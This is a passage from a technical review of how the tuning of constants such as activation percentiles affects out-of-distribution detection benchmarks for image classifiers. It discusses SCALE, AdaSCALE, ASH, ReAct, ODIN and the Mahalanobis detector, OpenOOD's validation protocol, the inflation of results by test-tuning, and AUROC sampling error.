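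Xu, Chen and colleagues report the two groups separately for SCALE. They used a ResNet-50 on OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark and tried seven percentiles from 65 to 95 in steps of five. AUROC rose up to 85 for both groups and then fell, so the two groups agree on the best value, at least to within the five-point steps of the grid. The amount at stake differs, as a comparison of two settings shows:

| SCALE percentile | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC |
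|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 61.65 | 79.83 | 22.21 | 95.02 |
| 85 | 59.76 | 81.36 | 16.53 | 96.53 |

Raising the cut-off from 70 to 85 adds about 1.5 points of AUROC on both near-OOD and far-OOD data. FPR95 falls by 1.89 points on near-OOD data and by 5.68 points on far-OOD data, which are relative drops of 3 percent and 26 percent.

In AdaSCALE, whose percentile varies from image to image between the bounds p_min and p_max, the groups no longer agree. Regmi fixed p_max at 85 and varied p_min, again with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

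| p_min | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 62.54 | 79.60 | 21.62 | 95.19 |
| 75 | 58.57 | 81.68 | 19.86 | 95.62 |
| 80 | 58.98 | 78.98 | 17.84 | 96.14 |
| 85 | 67.76 | 74.20 | 21.44 | 95.39 |

Near-OOD results are best at a cut-off of 75 and far-OOD results at 80, on both metrics. The main results use 80, which lowers near-OOD AUROC by 2.70 points compared with 75. Using 75 instead would raise far-OOD FPR95 by 2.02 points. Averaging the two groups doesn't give a single best cut-off, because average AUROC is best at 75 and average FPR95 is best at 80.

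Near-OOD AUROC varies by 7.48 points across cut-off settings, compared with 0.95 points for far-OOD AUROC. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, since far-OOD AUROC is already above 95 percent. The distance from a perfect AUROC is 41 percent larger at the worst setting than at the best for near-OOD data, and 25 percent larger for far-OOD data. The relative change in FPR95 is greater for far-OOD data, at 21 percent compared with 16 percent, so neither group is more sensitive on every measure.

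The last row of the table is SCALE itself, because both bounds equal 85 and every image gets the same percentile. Yet its near-OOD AUROC is 74.20 percent here and 81.36 percent in the results of Xu, Chen and colleagues. The most likely reason is that Regmi adds ImageNet-O to SSB-hard and NINCO in the near group. If SCALE's results on those two are the same in both papers, its AUROC on ImageNet-O must be about 60 percent. A third of the near-OOD average depends on a dataset that OpenOOD's near group doesn't contain, and that dataset may largely determine which p_min gives the highest average.

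Regmi also came close to measuring a default loss by fixing p_min at 60 and tuning only p_max. This raised FPR95, averaged over eight networks, from 61.17 to 62.29 percent on near-OOD data and from 30.11 to 32.72 percent on far-OOD data. Regmi calls the difference trivial, which is easier to accept for near-OOD data than for far-OOD data, where false acceptances rise by 9 percent.

### The effect of the metric and of other constants

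Even within the near-OOD group, AUROC and FPR95 can favor different cut-offs. With AdaSCALE's other constants at their defaults, raising p_max from 85 to 90 on the ResNet-50 improves AUROC from 78.98 to 79.68 percent but worsens FPR95 from 58.97 to 69.47 percent. Choosing p_max by AUROC would therefore let through about ten more OOD images in every hundred.

The effect of changing one constant also depends on the values of the others. AdaSCALE's weight λ controls how much the shift in an image's largest activations affects the choice of percentile. Regmi varied λ and p_max together on near-OOD data. The table gives AUROC at each setting, then the spread of both metrics over the three values of p_max.

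| λ | AUROC, p_max = 85 | AUROC, p_max = 90 | AUROC, p_max = 95 | Spread in AUROC | Spread in FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74.12 | 66.06 | 56.09 | 18.03 | 21.74 |
| 1 | 75.45 | 69.32 | 60.11 | 15.34 | 21.92 |
| 10 (default) | 78.98 | 79.68 | 76.26 | 3.42 | 19.80 |
| 100 | 78.10 | 79.67 | 78.51 | 1.57 | 12.40 |

Across the row, AUROC changes by only 1.57 points with λ = 100, but by 18.03 points with λ = 0.1, where it ends not far above chance. Most papers vary one constant at a time and hold the rest at their chosen values, so they test only one line of a larger grid, usually one that includes the best settings the researchers had already found.

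The effect is milder on a vision transformer (ViT-B-16). Its near-OOD FPR95 varies by only 0.73 points for p_max values from 80 to 95, although adding 75 to the grid raises the spread to 5.00 points. Regmi also tested 81 combinations of four constants, including p_max, on this network, and validation AUROC ranged from 84.69 to 87.79 percent, a spread of 3.10 points. Varying p_max alone, with the other three constants at their defaults, changed AUROC by only 0.43 points.

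### Why the best cut-off moves with the data

Different OOD datasets can favor different percentiles on the same network. Djurisic and colleagues added ASH-S to a nearest-neighbor detector on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and reported FPR95 for each dataset:

| Percentile | SVHN | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Places365 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 27.38 | 17.58 | 24.68 | 26.45 | 44.42 | 28.10 |
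| 70 | 26.71 | 16.80 | 24.48 | 26.26 | 43.99 | 27.65 |
| 75 | 25.86 | 15.97 | 24.67 | 26.22 | 43.46 | 27.24 |
| 80 | 25.06 | 14.84 | 25.02 | 26.21 | 43.35 | 26.90 |
| 85 | 24.61 | 14.07 | 26.64 | 26.74 | 43.78 | 27.17 |
| 90 | 24.26 | 13.49 | 30.11 | 28.09 | 44.97 | 28.18 |

The best percentile is 90 for SVHN (house numbers) and LSUN (scenes), 80 for Textures and Places365, and 70 for iSUN (scenes). Across percentiles, the average score varies by 1.28 points, less than the score on any single dataset, because some datasets improve while others get worse.

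For detectors that prune or scale, part of the explanation lies in how the activations are distributed. The share of an image's total activation that lies above the p-th percentile is Q_p/Q, the inverse of SCALE's ratio r. Let G(p) be the difference between the average shares of the two kinds of data:

G(p) = (Q_p/Q for OOD images) − (Q_p/Q for ID images)

The argument for SCALE relies on G(p) being positive, in which case scaling helps detection and pruning hurts it. Both effects reverse if G(p) is negative.

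The bell-curve model behind SCALE, in which the sign of G(p) depends on the ratio μ/σ, shows how this moves the best percentile. Suppose the ratio is 2 for ID images, 1 for OOD dataset A and 2.5 for OOD dataset B. Suppose also that the highest logit is twice as large for ID images as for either OOD dataset, which raises the ID log score by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 relative to both.

| Percentile | G(p), dataset A | ID lead over A | G(p), dataset B | ID lead over B |
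|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.126 | 1.14 | −0.033 | 0.53 |
| 85 | 0.088 | 1.63 | −0.022 | 0.35 |
| 95 | 0.040 | 3.51 | −0.010 | −0.39 |

A higher percentile gives the shape of the activations more weight relative to the logits. For dataset A, both the shape and the logits raise the scores of ID images relative to OOD images, so the gap keeps growing as the percentile rises. For dataset B, only the logits do, and by the 95th percentile the shape outweighs them and the OOD images score higher than the ID images. No single percentile is best for both datasets, even though the classifier and the ID data are the same.

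The model has no peak for dataset A because it leaves out the variation between individual images. In a ResNet-50, about 205 activations lie above the 90th percentile but only about 20 lie above the 99th, so the ratio becomes noisier as the cut-off rises. At some point, this noise outweighs the larger average lead.

SCALE requires μ/σ to be higher in ID data than in OOD data, and Guglielmo and Masana found that this condition fails in three of the four main OpenOOD setups. When the ratio is lower for ID images, G(p) in the model is negative at every percentile whose cut-off is above zero. Lowering the percentile then limits the harm, but no percentile makes the shape a helpful signal.

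Results on CIFAR are consistent with a weak or reversed signal. Regmi averaged results over two networks and found that SCALE, compared with the plain energy score, raised near-OOD FPR95 from 51.54 to 53.00 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 57.45 to 58.38 percent on CIFAR-100. On far-OOD data, SCALE lowered FPR95 by 0.31 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.93 points on CIFAR-100. ASH, which prunes activations, also did worse than the energy score on near-OOD data, with an FPR95 of 78.11 percent on CIFAR-10. This is only indirect evidence about pruning, because two of the three ASH variants also change the surviving activations.

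The analysis of OptFS suggests why the best edit can move further for OOD data that closely resemble ID data. Zhao and colleagues describe each kind of data by a vector of each activation interval's average contribution to the highest logit. This vector is a for ID data and b for an OOD dataset. Under their objective, the best set of factors points in the direction of a − b. Since b is unknown in practice, OptFS uses the direction of a instead.

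Subtracting b from a barely changes a's direction when b is short, as it is for easy OOD data. For iNaturalist, b is 0.48 times as long as a and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.97, so the directions of a and a − b differ by about 12 degrees. For ImageNet-O, b is 0.91 times as long as a and the cosine is 0.99. When two vectors are this similar, their difference is small and can point in almost any direction. Here it is roughly 50 degrees from a.

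The detection results follow the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues computed the factors for each of the eight OOD datasets from its own images and compared them with the factors from ID data alone. AUROC differed by less than 0.4 points for seven datasets, but rose from 59.33 to 70.19 percent for ImageNet-O. Resemblance to ID data doesn't always have this effect. For Species, which Zhao and colleagues also count as a challenging dataset, b is 0.72 times as long as a, but AUROC rose by only 0.10 points.

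## What data the constant is chosen on

Different OOD datasets can favor different cut-offs, so a published result depends partly on which images the researchers used to choose the constant. If those images came from the dataset they report results on, the detector had an advantage it may not have in use.

### Five protocols, ordered by exposure to the test data

A constant is test-tuned if researchers choose it on the same test images they report results on. Lee and Kang did this on purpose for four existing detectors. For ReAct, they tried eight clipping percentiles between 80 and 99.99 on each backbone and kept the one that did best on the test sets.

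A constant is target-tuned if they choose it on other images from the same OOD dataset. Lee and Kang ran this protocol on a detector that measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of each class. Its score is

nearest class distance − α × (variance of the distances to all classes)

and a high score means that the image looks OOD. They split every OOD dataset into halves, tried 41 values of α on one half and reported the result on the other. Each dataset could therefore have its own α.

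When researchers tune the constant on validation data, they choose its value on a single OOD set designated by the benchmark and keep that value for every test set. In OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark, for example, they pick the value that does best on a reserved part of OpenImage-O and use it for SSB-hard, NINCO and the other test sets.

Surrogate tuning replaces real OOD images with artificial ones. One version of the 2018 Mahalanobis detector uses adversarial examples, which are ID images with small changes computed to mislead the classifier. In *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) object that someone still has to choose the size of those changes, and that the original paper doesn't discuss how.

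Some detectors have no constant to tune. Lee and Kang's VarRatio subtracts the logarithm of the variance from the logarithm of the nearest class distance. It uses the same two quantities as the score above, but without an α.

Researchers who tune on the test datasets can choose one constant for all of them or a separate one for each. Separate constants never give a worse average on the tuning images, because each dataset gets its own best value. In the previous section's CIFAR-10 sweep of ASH-S, choosing the best percentile for each dataset lowers the average FPR95 to 26.36 percent, from 26.90 percent with the best single percentile.

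### From per-dataset tuning to designated validation sets

Early evaluations paired one ID dataset with one OOD dataset, such as CIFAR-10 with SVHN. According to Techapanurak and colleagues, the 2018 ODIN paper set the temperature and the size of the pixel shift separately for each pair, using part of the target OOD dataset. Each row in a table of ODIN results could therefore come from a differently tuned detector.

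The Mahalanobis detector models each class's activations as a Gaussian distribution in several layers of the network, then fits a logistic regression to weight the layers. Lee and Kang point out that the detector has a separate set of weights for each OOD dataset, so its tuning involves more than one or two constants.

Zhang and colleagues say these two papers chose their constants on test samples, while Techapanurak and colleagues say they tuned on a portion of the target dataset. If the images used for the reported results included that portion, the results are test-tuned. Otherwise, they are target-tuned.

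A third method of the period used an ensemble of classifiers that each treat some training classes as OOD. Its creators set the constants on one dataset, iSUN, and tested the detector on others, which came closer to validation tuning.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little objected to the dependence on the target dataset in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Sample Detectors*. In the paper's protocol, as Techapanurak and colleagues describe it, the evaluator tunes the detector on one OOD dataset, averages the results over all the others, and repeats this with each dataset as the tuning set. Five datasets give five averages, each over four test sets, so a reader can see how much the choice of tuning set matters. Shafaei and colleagues concluded that none of the existing methods was ready for use, especially on images.

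With five datasets, Lee and Kang's hold-out protocol tunes on four and tests on the fifth, whereas the protocol of Shafaei and colleagues tunes on one and tests on the other four. Both keep the tested dataset out of the tuning data, but Lee and Kang tune their detector on a wider range of OOD images.

Datasets with different names can still come from the same source. Techapanurak and colleagues used an expanded version of Shafaei and colleagues' protocol that included both cropped and resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN. A constant tuned on the cropped Tiny ImageNet images could therefore be tested on the resized ones. They also found that the widely used cropped images of both datasets had a black frame two pixels wide, so a detector tuned on one dataset and tested on the other would be exposed to the same frame both times. For their main results, they mostly used versions without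 the frame.

The full title of Generalized ODIN (Hsu and colleagues, 2020) includes the words "without learning from out-of-distribution data". Lee and Kang list the paper among the works that removed the dependence on OOD tuning data, but Zhang and colleagues list it among those that chose constants on test samples. These descriptions conflict, and the title alone is not enough to tell which is right.

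In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues made separate tuning data part of the benchmark. They call tuning on test OOD data erroneous and say it leads to overoptimistic results. They also acknowledge a related fault in their first version, where the OOD images supplied for training shared classes with the OOD test images, so a detector trained on them could learn to recognize the test classes.

### What OpenOOD's rule holds out

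OpenOOD provides two sets of images for tuning. The ID set contains 1,000 images from the CIFAR test set or 5,000 from the ImageNet validation set, leaving the other 9,000 or 45,000 for testing. The OOD set contains 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images for CIFAR and 1,763 OpenImage-O images for ImageNet. For a post-hoc detector, the software tries each value of the constant on a list, computes the AUROC between the two tuning sets, and uses the value with the highest AUROC for the final test.

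Zhang and colleagues state that the OOD tuning images and the OOD test images have no classes in common. For CIFAR, the 1,000 tuning images come from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that they removed from the test set. For ImageNet, the tuning images come from OpenImage-O, and the paper doesn't explain how they were selected or how their classes were kept separate. It gives only the number of images, which is a tenth of the 17,632 that Lee and Kang count in the whole dataset and would be consistent with a random draw.

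Both datasets also appear among the reported test sets, as Lee and Kang note. The same constant is therefore target-tuned for one test set and held out for the others. How much this affects the published averages depends on the group:

| ID dataset | OOD tuning images | Test set from the same dataset | Share of near-OOD average | Share of far-OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 1,000 from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes | Tiny ImageNet | One half | None |
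| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | 1,763 from OpenImage-O | OpenImage-O | None | One third |

Suppose tuning on data from the same dataset as one of the test sets raises AUROC on that test set by 3 points and has no effect on the others. The near-OOD average for CIFAR would rise by 1.5 points and the far-OOD average for ImageNet by 1 point, while the other two group averages would not change. A reader who wants a fully held-out result from OpenOOD can leave out the one overlapping test set.

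The designated sets also differ in difficulty. ImageNet detectors are tuned on a far-OOD dataset, and CIFAR detectors on a near-OOD dataset. If near-OOD and far-OOD data favor different constants, as they did for AdaSCALE, this puts near-OOD results at a disadvantage on ImageNet and far-OOD results at a disadvantage on CIFAR. Part of a measured gap between near-OOD and far-OOD results could come from this mismatch.

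OOD images can influence a result even when the detector has no constant. Zhang and colleagues also use the tuning sets to choose which training checkpoint of a network to keep. This doesn't affect their results for post-hoc detectors on ImageNet-1K, where they use networks that others had already trained.

In their experiments with validation tuning, Lee and Kang use the same datasets as OpenOOD but split them differently. They tune on half of OpenImage-O or half of Tiny ImageNet, several times as many images as OpenOOD reserves for tuning.

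### Two tuning procedures from 2026

Tuning on test data has continued despite designated validation sets. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors on images with unfamiliar artifacts, such as ink marks on photographs of skin. They report that most detectors find an artifact more easily if its color is similar to that of the part of the image the classifier relies on. For a classifier of reddish skin lesions, for example, red ink is easier to detect than black ink.

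Their search covered 3,795 settings. For each category of artifact, they kept the setting with the highest mean AUROC over 25 training runs and reported that mean. They describe no separate images for choosing the setting, so the results are tuned on the test images, separately for each category.

Some test sets are very small. The one for metal nuts has 16 OOD and 71 ID images. For a single network, an AUROC of 70 percent measured on so few images has a standard error of roughly eight points. Averaging over 25 training runs reduces random variation from training, but the same 16 OOD images can favor the same setting in every run.

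The detectors also had very different numbers of settings to choose from. On a ResNet-18, the nearest-neighbor detector had 330 (66 layers times five neighbor counts), ReAct had four, and the highest softmax probability had one. If all of a detector's settings were equally good and their measured results differed only by independent noise with a standard deviation of one point, the best of four would beat the mean by about 1.0 point on average, and the best of 330 by about 2.9 points. Real settings are neither equally good nor independent, so these figures only illustrate how searching more settings can help a detector.

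Anthony and colleagues show how much the choice of layer matters for the Mahalanobis detector. In most layers of a ResNet-18, red ink was easier to detect than purple or black ink. In some layers it was no easier, so a researcher who tested only one of those would have missed the effect. They conclude that a fair evaluation has to search many settings.

That justifies reporting many settings, but not reporting only the best one for each artifact. Suppose one layer has an AUROC of 90 percent for red ink and 60 for black, and another has 70 for red and 75 for black. Choosing the best layer for each color gives 90 and 75, a gap of 15 points, but the gap is 30 points in the first layer and −5 in the second. Plotting all layers, as they do for the Mahalanobis detector, shows such differences.

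*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) provides a separate tuning set. The dataset contains 3.1 million images of small objects in free fall, photographed by an industrial sorting machine. The classifiers learn to distinguish kinds of food, such as seven classes of almond products or twelve varieties of wheat. Non-food objects, such as glass and stones, make up the far-OOD group.

They removed six of the 57 non-food classes and drew 10,000 images from those six for tuning. The other 51 classes stayed in the far-OOD test set. Eight of the 22 detectors they tested had constants to search, with between five and 77 settings each. They tuned all eight on the same ID and OOD validation sets.

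This keeps the tuning classes out of the test, but the tuning images, the near-OOD images (other foods) and the far-OOD images all come from the same machine, with the same lighting and blue background. Only the extreme group (photographs from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures) and the synthetic group come from other sources. A single tuned constant is tested on all of these groups.

### The argument against test tuning

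The case against tuning on the reported OOD data has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In use, OOD inputs come from a source that nobody knows when choosing the constant.
2. The best constant depends on the source.
3. The researchers chose the constant using the source on which they report results.
4. The reported result is therefore better than the detector's performance in use.

Techapanurak and colleagues argue that the source of OOD data is unknown because the definition of such data makes it more natural to assume an unknown distribution. Anthony and colleagues also say that the types of input a deployed model will receive are not known in advance, although they tune on each type.

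Some users know which OOD inputs to expect. The operator of a food-sorting machine can collect glass, stones and cigarette butts, and a hospital knows that some photographs will contain ink. If these are the only OOD inputs that matter, tuning on examples of them is sensible, and a test on new examples gives a fair estimate of performance. But the test measures only how well the system finds hazards already listed, and the operator could also train an ordinary classifier to find those. A detector of unfamiliar inputs is most useful for hazards that are not on the list.

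Whether the best constant depends on the source is an empirical question, and for some detectors it may not. If the same value is best for every source, or if performance hardly changes with the value, tuning on the test data gains nothing. Techapanurak and colleagues accept this, and say that tuning on assumed OOD samples would be fine if the constants generalized to the inputs met in practice. They cite the results of Shafaei and colleagues as evidence that the constants don't generalize.

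Researchers who target-tune can object to the third premise by saying they never saw the test images. Lee and Kang answer that tuning and testing on separate images only rules out memorizing individual images. Both halves of a dataset have the same subjects and were collected and processed the same way, so a detector can learn to recognize the dataset and pass a test on the unseen half.

This answer is stronger for fits with many weights than for a single constant. Choosing one of seven percentiles can convey at most log₂ 7 (about 2.8) bits of information about the tuning data, so it can capture little of what a dataset looks like. The premise may be true in both cases, but the resulting error need not be equally large. A later section gives measurements.

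Even if all three premises hold, they establish only that tuning gives the detector an advantage on the reported datasets. Its performance in use may not be lower than the reported number, because the OOD inputs in use may be easier than the test sets. Errors in the test sets can also lower the reported score. Krumpl and colleagues point out in the ICONIC-444 paper that some OOD test images for ImageNet contain ImageNet classes, so a detector loses points for correctly accepting them. A safer conclusion is that the tuned detector likely scores better on these test sets than it would have if the same procedure had not used them for tuning.

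### Best-case tuning as a fair comparison

Another defense is that the whole argument is correct but doesn't matter for comparing methods. If every detector gets its best constant, none loses because of a badly chosen value. Anthony and colleagues give this reason for their wide search.

The defense works well for the claim that an untuned detector beats tuned ones. Lee and Kang gave test-tuned constants to ReAct, GEN, a nearest-neighbor detector and ViM (which combines features and logits), while their own VarRatio had no constant to tune. They reason that a detector that loses even with this advantage would lose under any protocol. Averaged over 11 ImageNet backbones, GEN was the best of the four with an AUROC of 86.01 percent, and VarRatio reached 89.08 percent. No other value in the search could have raised GEN's average above VarRatio's, although a value outside the search might have.

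A comparison is less informative when the winning detector had its constant chosen on the test images. On the near-OOD group for CIFAR-100, GEN scored 78.94 percent and VarRatio, which has no constant, scored 76.54 percent. Some of GEN's lead may come from choosing its constant on the test images. But the plain softmax score, which also has no constant, reached 78.06 percent, which is independent evidence that VarRatio is weak on this group.

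Giving every detector its best constant doesn't make the comparison fair, because it ignores how hard that constant is to find. Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 80 percent at every setting, while detector B has 85 percent at one setting and 70 percent at all the others. B ranks first when both are tuned to their best setting, but a user who can't identify B's one good setting is better off with A.

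Researchers in domain generalization, who train models on several kinds of data and test them on a kind absent from training, have a rule for such cases. As Lee and Kang report, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) call any choice that uses the test domain "oracle selection" and ask researchers to label results obtained that way. The rule allows best-case results as long as readers can tell them apart from the rest.

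According to Lee and Kang, OOD detection has not adopted this rule, though they mark the four test-tuned detectors with a star in their own comparison. Across the field, the rule would require labeling the results of Anthony and colleagues and all target-tuned results, since using other images from the test dataset still uses the test domain. In OpenOOD, it would apply to tuned detectors' results on Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR and on OpenImage-O for ImageNet, and to every average that includes them.

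## Whether results depend on the tuning dataset

A hyperparameter value chosen on OOD images can perform poorly on other data for two reasons. It may work best on the sampled images by chance, or it may suit the dataset they came from but not others. Using more images from the same dataset reduces only the first problem.

### Error from sampling images

Suppose a detector would reach an AUROC of 85 percent on some OOD dataset if it had unlimited images. A test with 10,000 ID and 10,000 OOD images compares 100 million pairs. If the pairs were independent, the standard error, the typical size of a chance error, would be only 0.004 points. But each image appears in 10,000 pairs, so one odd image affects many comparisons at once. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, give a formula that allows for this. With A for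 the AUROC, it is

(standard error)² = [A(1 − A) + (n_OOD − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_ID − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_ID × n_OOD)

Q₁ is the probability that two random OOD images both look less familiar than one random ID image. Q₂ is the probability that one random OOD image looks less familiar than both of two random ID images. Both depend on how the scores are distributed. For exponential distributions, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Here they are 0.739 and 0.781, which gives a standard error of 0.27 points.

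Cortes and Mohri (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve*, consider the assumption of exponential scores loosely justified. The assumption matters little in this example, because two bell curves of equal width also give a standard error of 0.27 points.

Trying several settings and keeping the best adds to the error. If seven settings are equally good and their errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest measured score exceeds the true score by 1.35 standard errors on average.

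| ID images | OOD images | Standard error of AUROC | Average gain from picking the best of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2.75 | 3.72 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 1.17 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Real gains are smaller because all seven settings score the same images, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two settings' errors is 0.9, the gain in the last row drops from 0.37 to 0.12 points. The gain also drops if one setting is clearly better than the rest, since luck then rarely affects the choice.

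The gain inflates a result only if researchers choose the constant and report the result on the same images. If they tune on separate images, chance can lead them to choose a slightly worse constant, but it doesn't inflate the reported number. OpenOOD's tuning data for CIFAR, with 1,000 images of each kind, correspond to the middle row of the table.

### Why five or six datasets are a small sample

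Testing on SVHN shows only how a detector handles house numbers, no matter how many images are used. For a claim about OOD data in general, the sample size is the number of datasets, which in OpenOOD is six for each CIFAR benchmark and five for each ImageNet benchmark.

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, tested detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, using a ResNet-34. On their CIFAR-10 classifier, the plain softmax score had an AUROC of 74.3 percent for CelebA (faces), 86.7 for CIFAR-100, 90.0 for Tiny ImageNet, 93.2 for LSUN and 95.0 for SVHN. The average is 87.8, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. As an estimate for datasets in general, this average has a standard error of 8.2/√5 = 3.7 points, about 13 times the sampling error calculated above, and a 95 percent confidence interval of 78 to 98 percent.

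Comparing two detectors on the same datasets removes part of this variation, because a hard dataset is often hard for both. The next table shows the Mahalanobis detector's average lead over the softmax score in Tajwar and colleagues' results. Their version of the detector uses only the penultimate layer and does not perturb the input, so it has no hyperparameters to tune.

| ID dataset | Number of OOD datasets | Average lead in AUROC | Standard error | 95 percent interval |
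|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 1.92 | 0.55 | 0.4 to 3.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 1.90 | 1.89 | −3.4 to 7.2 |

The Mahalanobis detector's average lead over the softmax score is almost the same on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but it is consistent only on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the detector leads by 7.4 points for SVHN and trails by 2.8 points for CIFAR-10, so a different five datasets could easily have put the softmax score ahead.

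Even these intervals are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the datasets were a random sample of everything a detector might encounter. Researchers use the datasets that are available, and some of these have related origins, such as the resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN used here, which were both prepared for the ODIN paper. Five datasets may therefore provide less information than five independent ones. Counting wins doesn't solve the problem either, because a detector that is better on exactly half of all datasets would win on at least four out of five randomly chosen ones about 19 percent of the time.

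Tajwar and colleagues found that no detector was best on all 16 pairs. The Mahalanobis detector beat the softmax score on 14 pairs and ODIN on 12. When they trained the classifiers on a tenth of the data, the Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on only three pairs.

They use two toy datasets to show that such reversals need not come from faulty experiments. In one, the two ID classes are clustered around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the OOD points around (6.5, 6.5). If a linear classifier's boundary lies halfway between the classes, the class centers are about 5.7 units from it and the OOD points about 17.7 units. Confidence grows with distance from the boundary, so the OOD points get the highest softmax scores and AUROC is 0 percent. Scoring points by their distance to the nearest training point instead gives an AUROC of 100 percent.

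In the other toy dataset, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, where confidence is low, and a few stray ID points lie near them. The softmax score reaches 100 percent, while the distance score falls to 32.5 percent. Which detector is better depends on where the OOD data lie, and so do the best values for a detector's constants. A benchmark that designates a single tuning dataset cannot show how much the result would change with another.

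### Tuning the same detectors on different datasets

Mondal and colleagues measured this variation with two backbones, DenseNet-101 and ResNet-18, by tuning several detectors on different OOD datasets from OpenOOD. For each test set, they plotted the mean and standard deviation of FPR95 over the tuning sets. They report that the variation is large enough to change the detectors' ranking, but they show its size as error bars and don't state it in the text.

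Overlapping error bars alone do not prove that the ranking changes, because if a poor tuning set hurts all detectors equally, their bars can overlap while their order stays the same. Stronger evidence comes from the same paper's AUROC results for five detectors that Mondal and colleagues tuned once on random-noise images and once on adversarial examples. The table averages these results over OpenOOD's test sets, with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K.

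| Detector | Number of constants | CIFAR-100, tuned on noise | CIFAR-100, tuned on adversarial examples | ImageNet, tuned on noise | ImageNet, tuned on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 76.77 | 79.22 | 87.16 | 84.98 |
| ASH-B | 1 | 79.11 | 79.23 | 87.61 | 88.63 |
| Nearest neighbor | 1 | 81.50 | 81.51 | 71.36 | 82.55 |
| VRA+ | 3 | 68.66 | 79.14 | 82.33 | 83.18 |
| PLF | 7 | 67.60 | 80.07 | 84.52 | 84.16 |

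On CIFAR-100, PLF ranks last when tuned on noise and second when tuned on adversarial examples. On ImageNet, the five detectors rank in the same order with both kinds of tuning data, although the gaps between them change substantially.

Mondal and colleagues tuned percentiles in ASH-B, VRA+ and PLF, and the ceiling itself in ReAct, so four of the five rows directly concern activation percentiles. Neither adversarial examples nor noise was consistently better as tuning data, even for ReAct, which has only one constant. ReAct did 2.45 points better with adversarial examples on CIFAR-100 and 2.18 points better with noise on ImageNet.

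Mondal and colleagues conclude that results vary most with the tuning dataset for detectors with many hyperparameters. The CIFAR-100 results fit this conclusion, since VRA+ and PLF change by more than ten points and the others by less than three. The ImageNet averages don't fit it, because the largest change, 11.19 points, is for nearest-neighbor scoring, which has only one hyperparameter.

A stable average can also hide large changes on individual datasets. PLF's ImageNet average differs by only 0.36 points between the two kinds of tuning data, but tuning on noise lowers its AUROC by 7.39 points on SSB-hard and raises it by 5.20 points on Textures. ASH-B's average on CIFAR-100 barely changes either, but switching from noise to adversarial examples raises its AUROC by 4.36 points on MNIST and lowers it by 2.31 points on Textures.

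Random noise looks nothing like a photograph, so switching between two collections of real images would probably change the results less than the table shows. Even so, the averages for ReAct and ASH-B change by at most 2.5 points. That is far more than sampling error would explain on test sets of this size, but it is small compared with the changes found in older detectors.

### Earlier evidence from ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector

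Before ReAct appeared, researchers had already noticed that results depend on the tuning data. Their experiments therefore concern constants from other methods, mainly ODIN's temperature and pixel shift and the layer weights of the full Mahalanobis detector.

Techapanurak and colleagues tuned both detectors on each OOD dataset in turn and repeated this for five training runs. The table shows AUROC for four test sets with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. "Same source" means they tuned the detector on part of the OOD dataset it was tested on. The other columns give the mean over all other tuning sets, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

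| Test set | Softmax score | ODIN, same source | ODIN, other sources | Mahalanobis, same source | Mahalanobis, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 90.28 | 95.11 | 89.81 (5.11) | 98.89 | 82.92 (27.86) |
| Food-101 | 89.87 | 92.06 | 87.43 (4.92) | 80.38 | 73.10 (8.68) |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 92.67 | 97.20 | 96.43 (1.64) | 98.91 | 92.97 (10.27) |
| iSUN | 93.62 | 97.92 | 97.33 (1.15) | 98.95 | 93.33 (9.83) |

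(The caption of the original table describes its rows as tuning sets. They must be test sets, because the softmax results match those listed by test set elsewhere in the paper.)

When tuned on other datasets, ODIN did slightly worse on SVHN than the softmax score, which needs no tuning. The Mahalanobis detector had almost perfect results on SVHN when tuned on SVHN. When it was tuned on other datasets, its AUROC had a standard deviation of 27.86 points, which is possible only if some of them led to an AUROC well below 50 percent. With those hyperparameters, the detector tended to score SVHN's house numbers as more in-distribution than images of the kind the classifier was trained on. Part of each standard deviation comes from differences between training runs, but this part is probably small, because the softmax score on SVHN varies only with the training run and its standard deviation is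 2.47 points.

ODIN lost less than a point on resized Tiny ImageNet and iSUN, probably because several of the other tuning sets resemble them. Techapanurak and colleagues found that, on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector recognized resized Tiny ImageNet best after tuning on sets such as iSUN, resized LSUN or Gaussian noise. The best tuning sets for the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST were MNIST (digits) and notMNIST (letters). A tuning set thus seems to work best on test sets that look like it.

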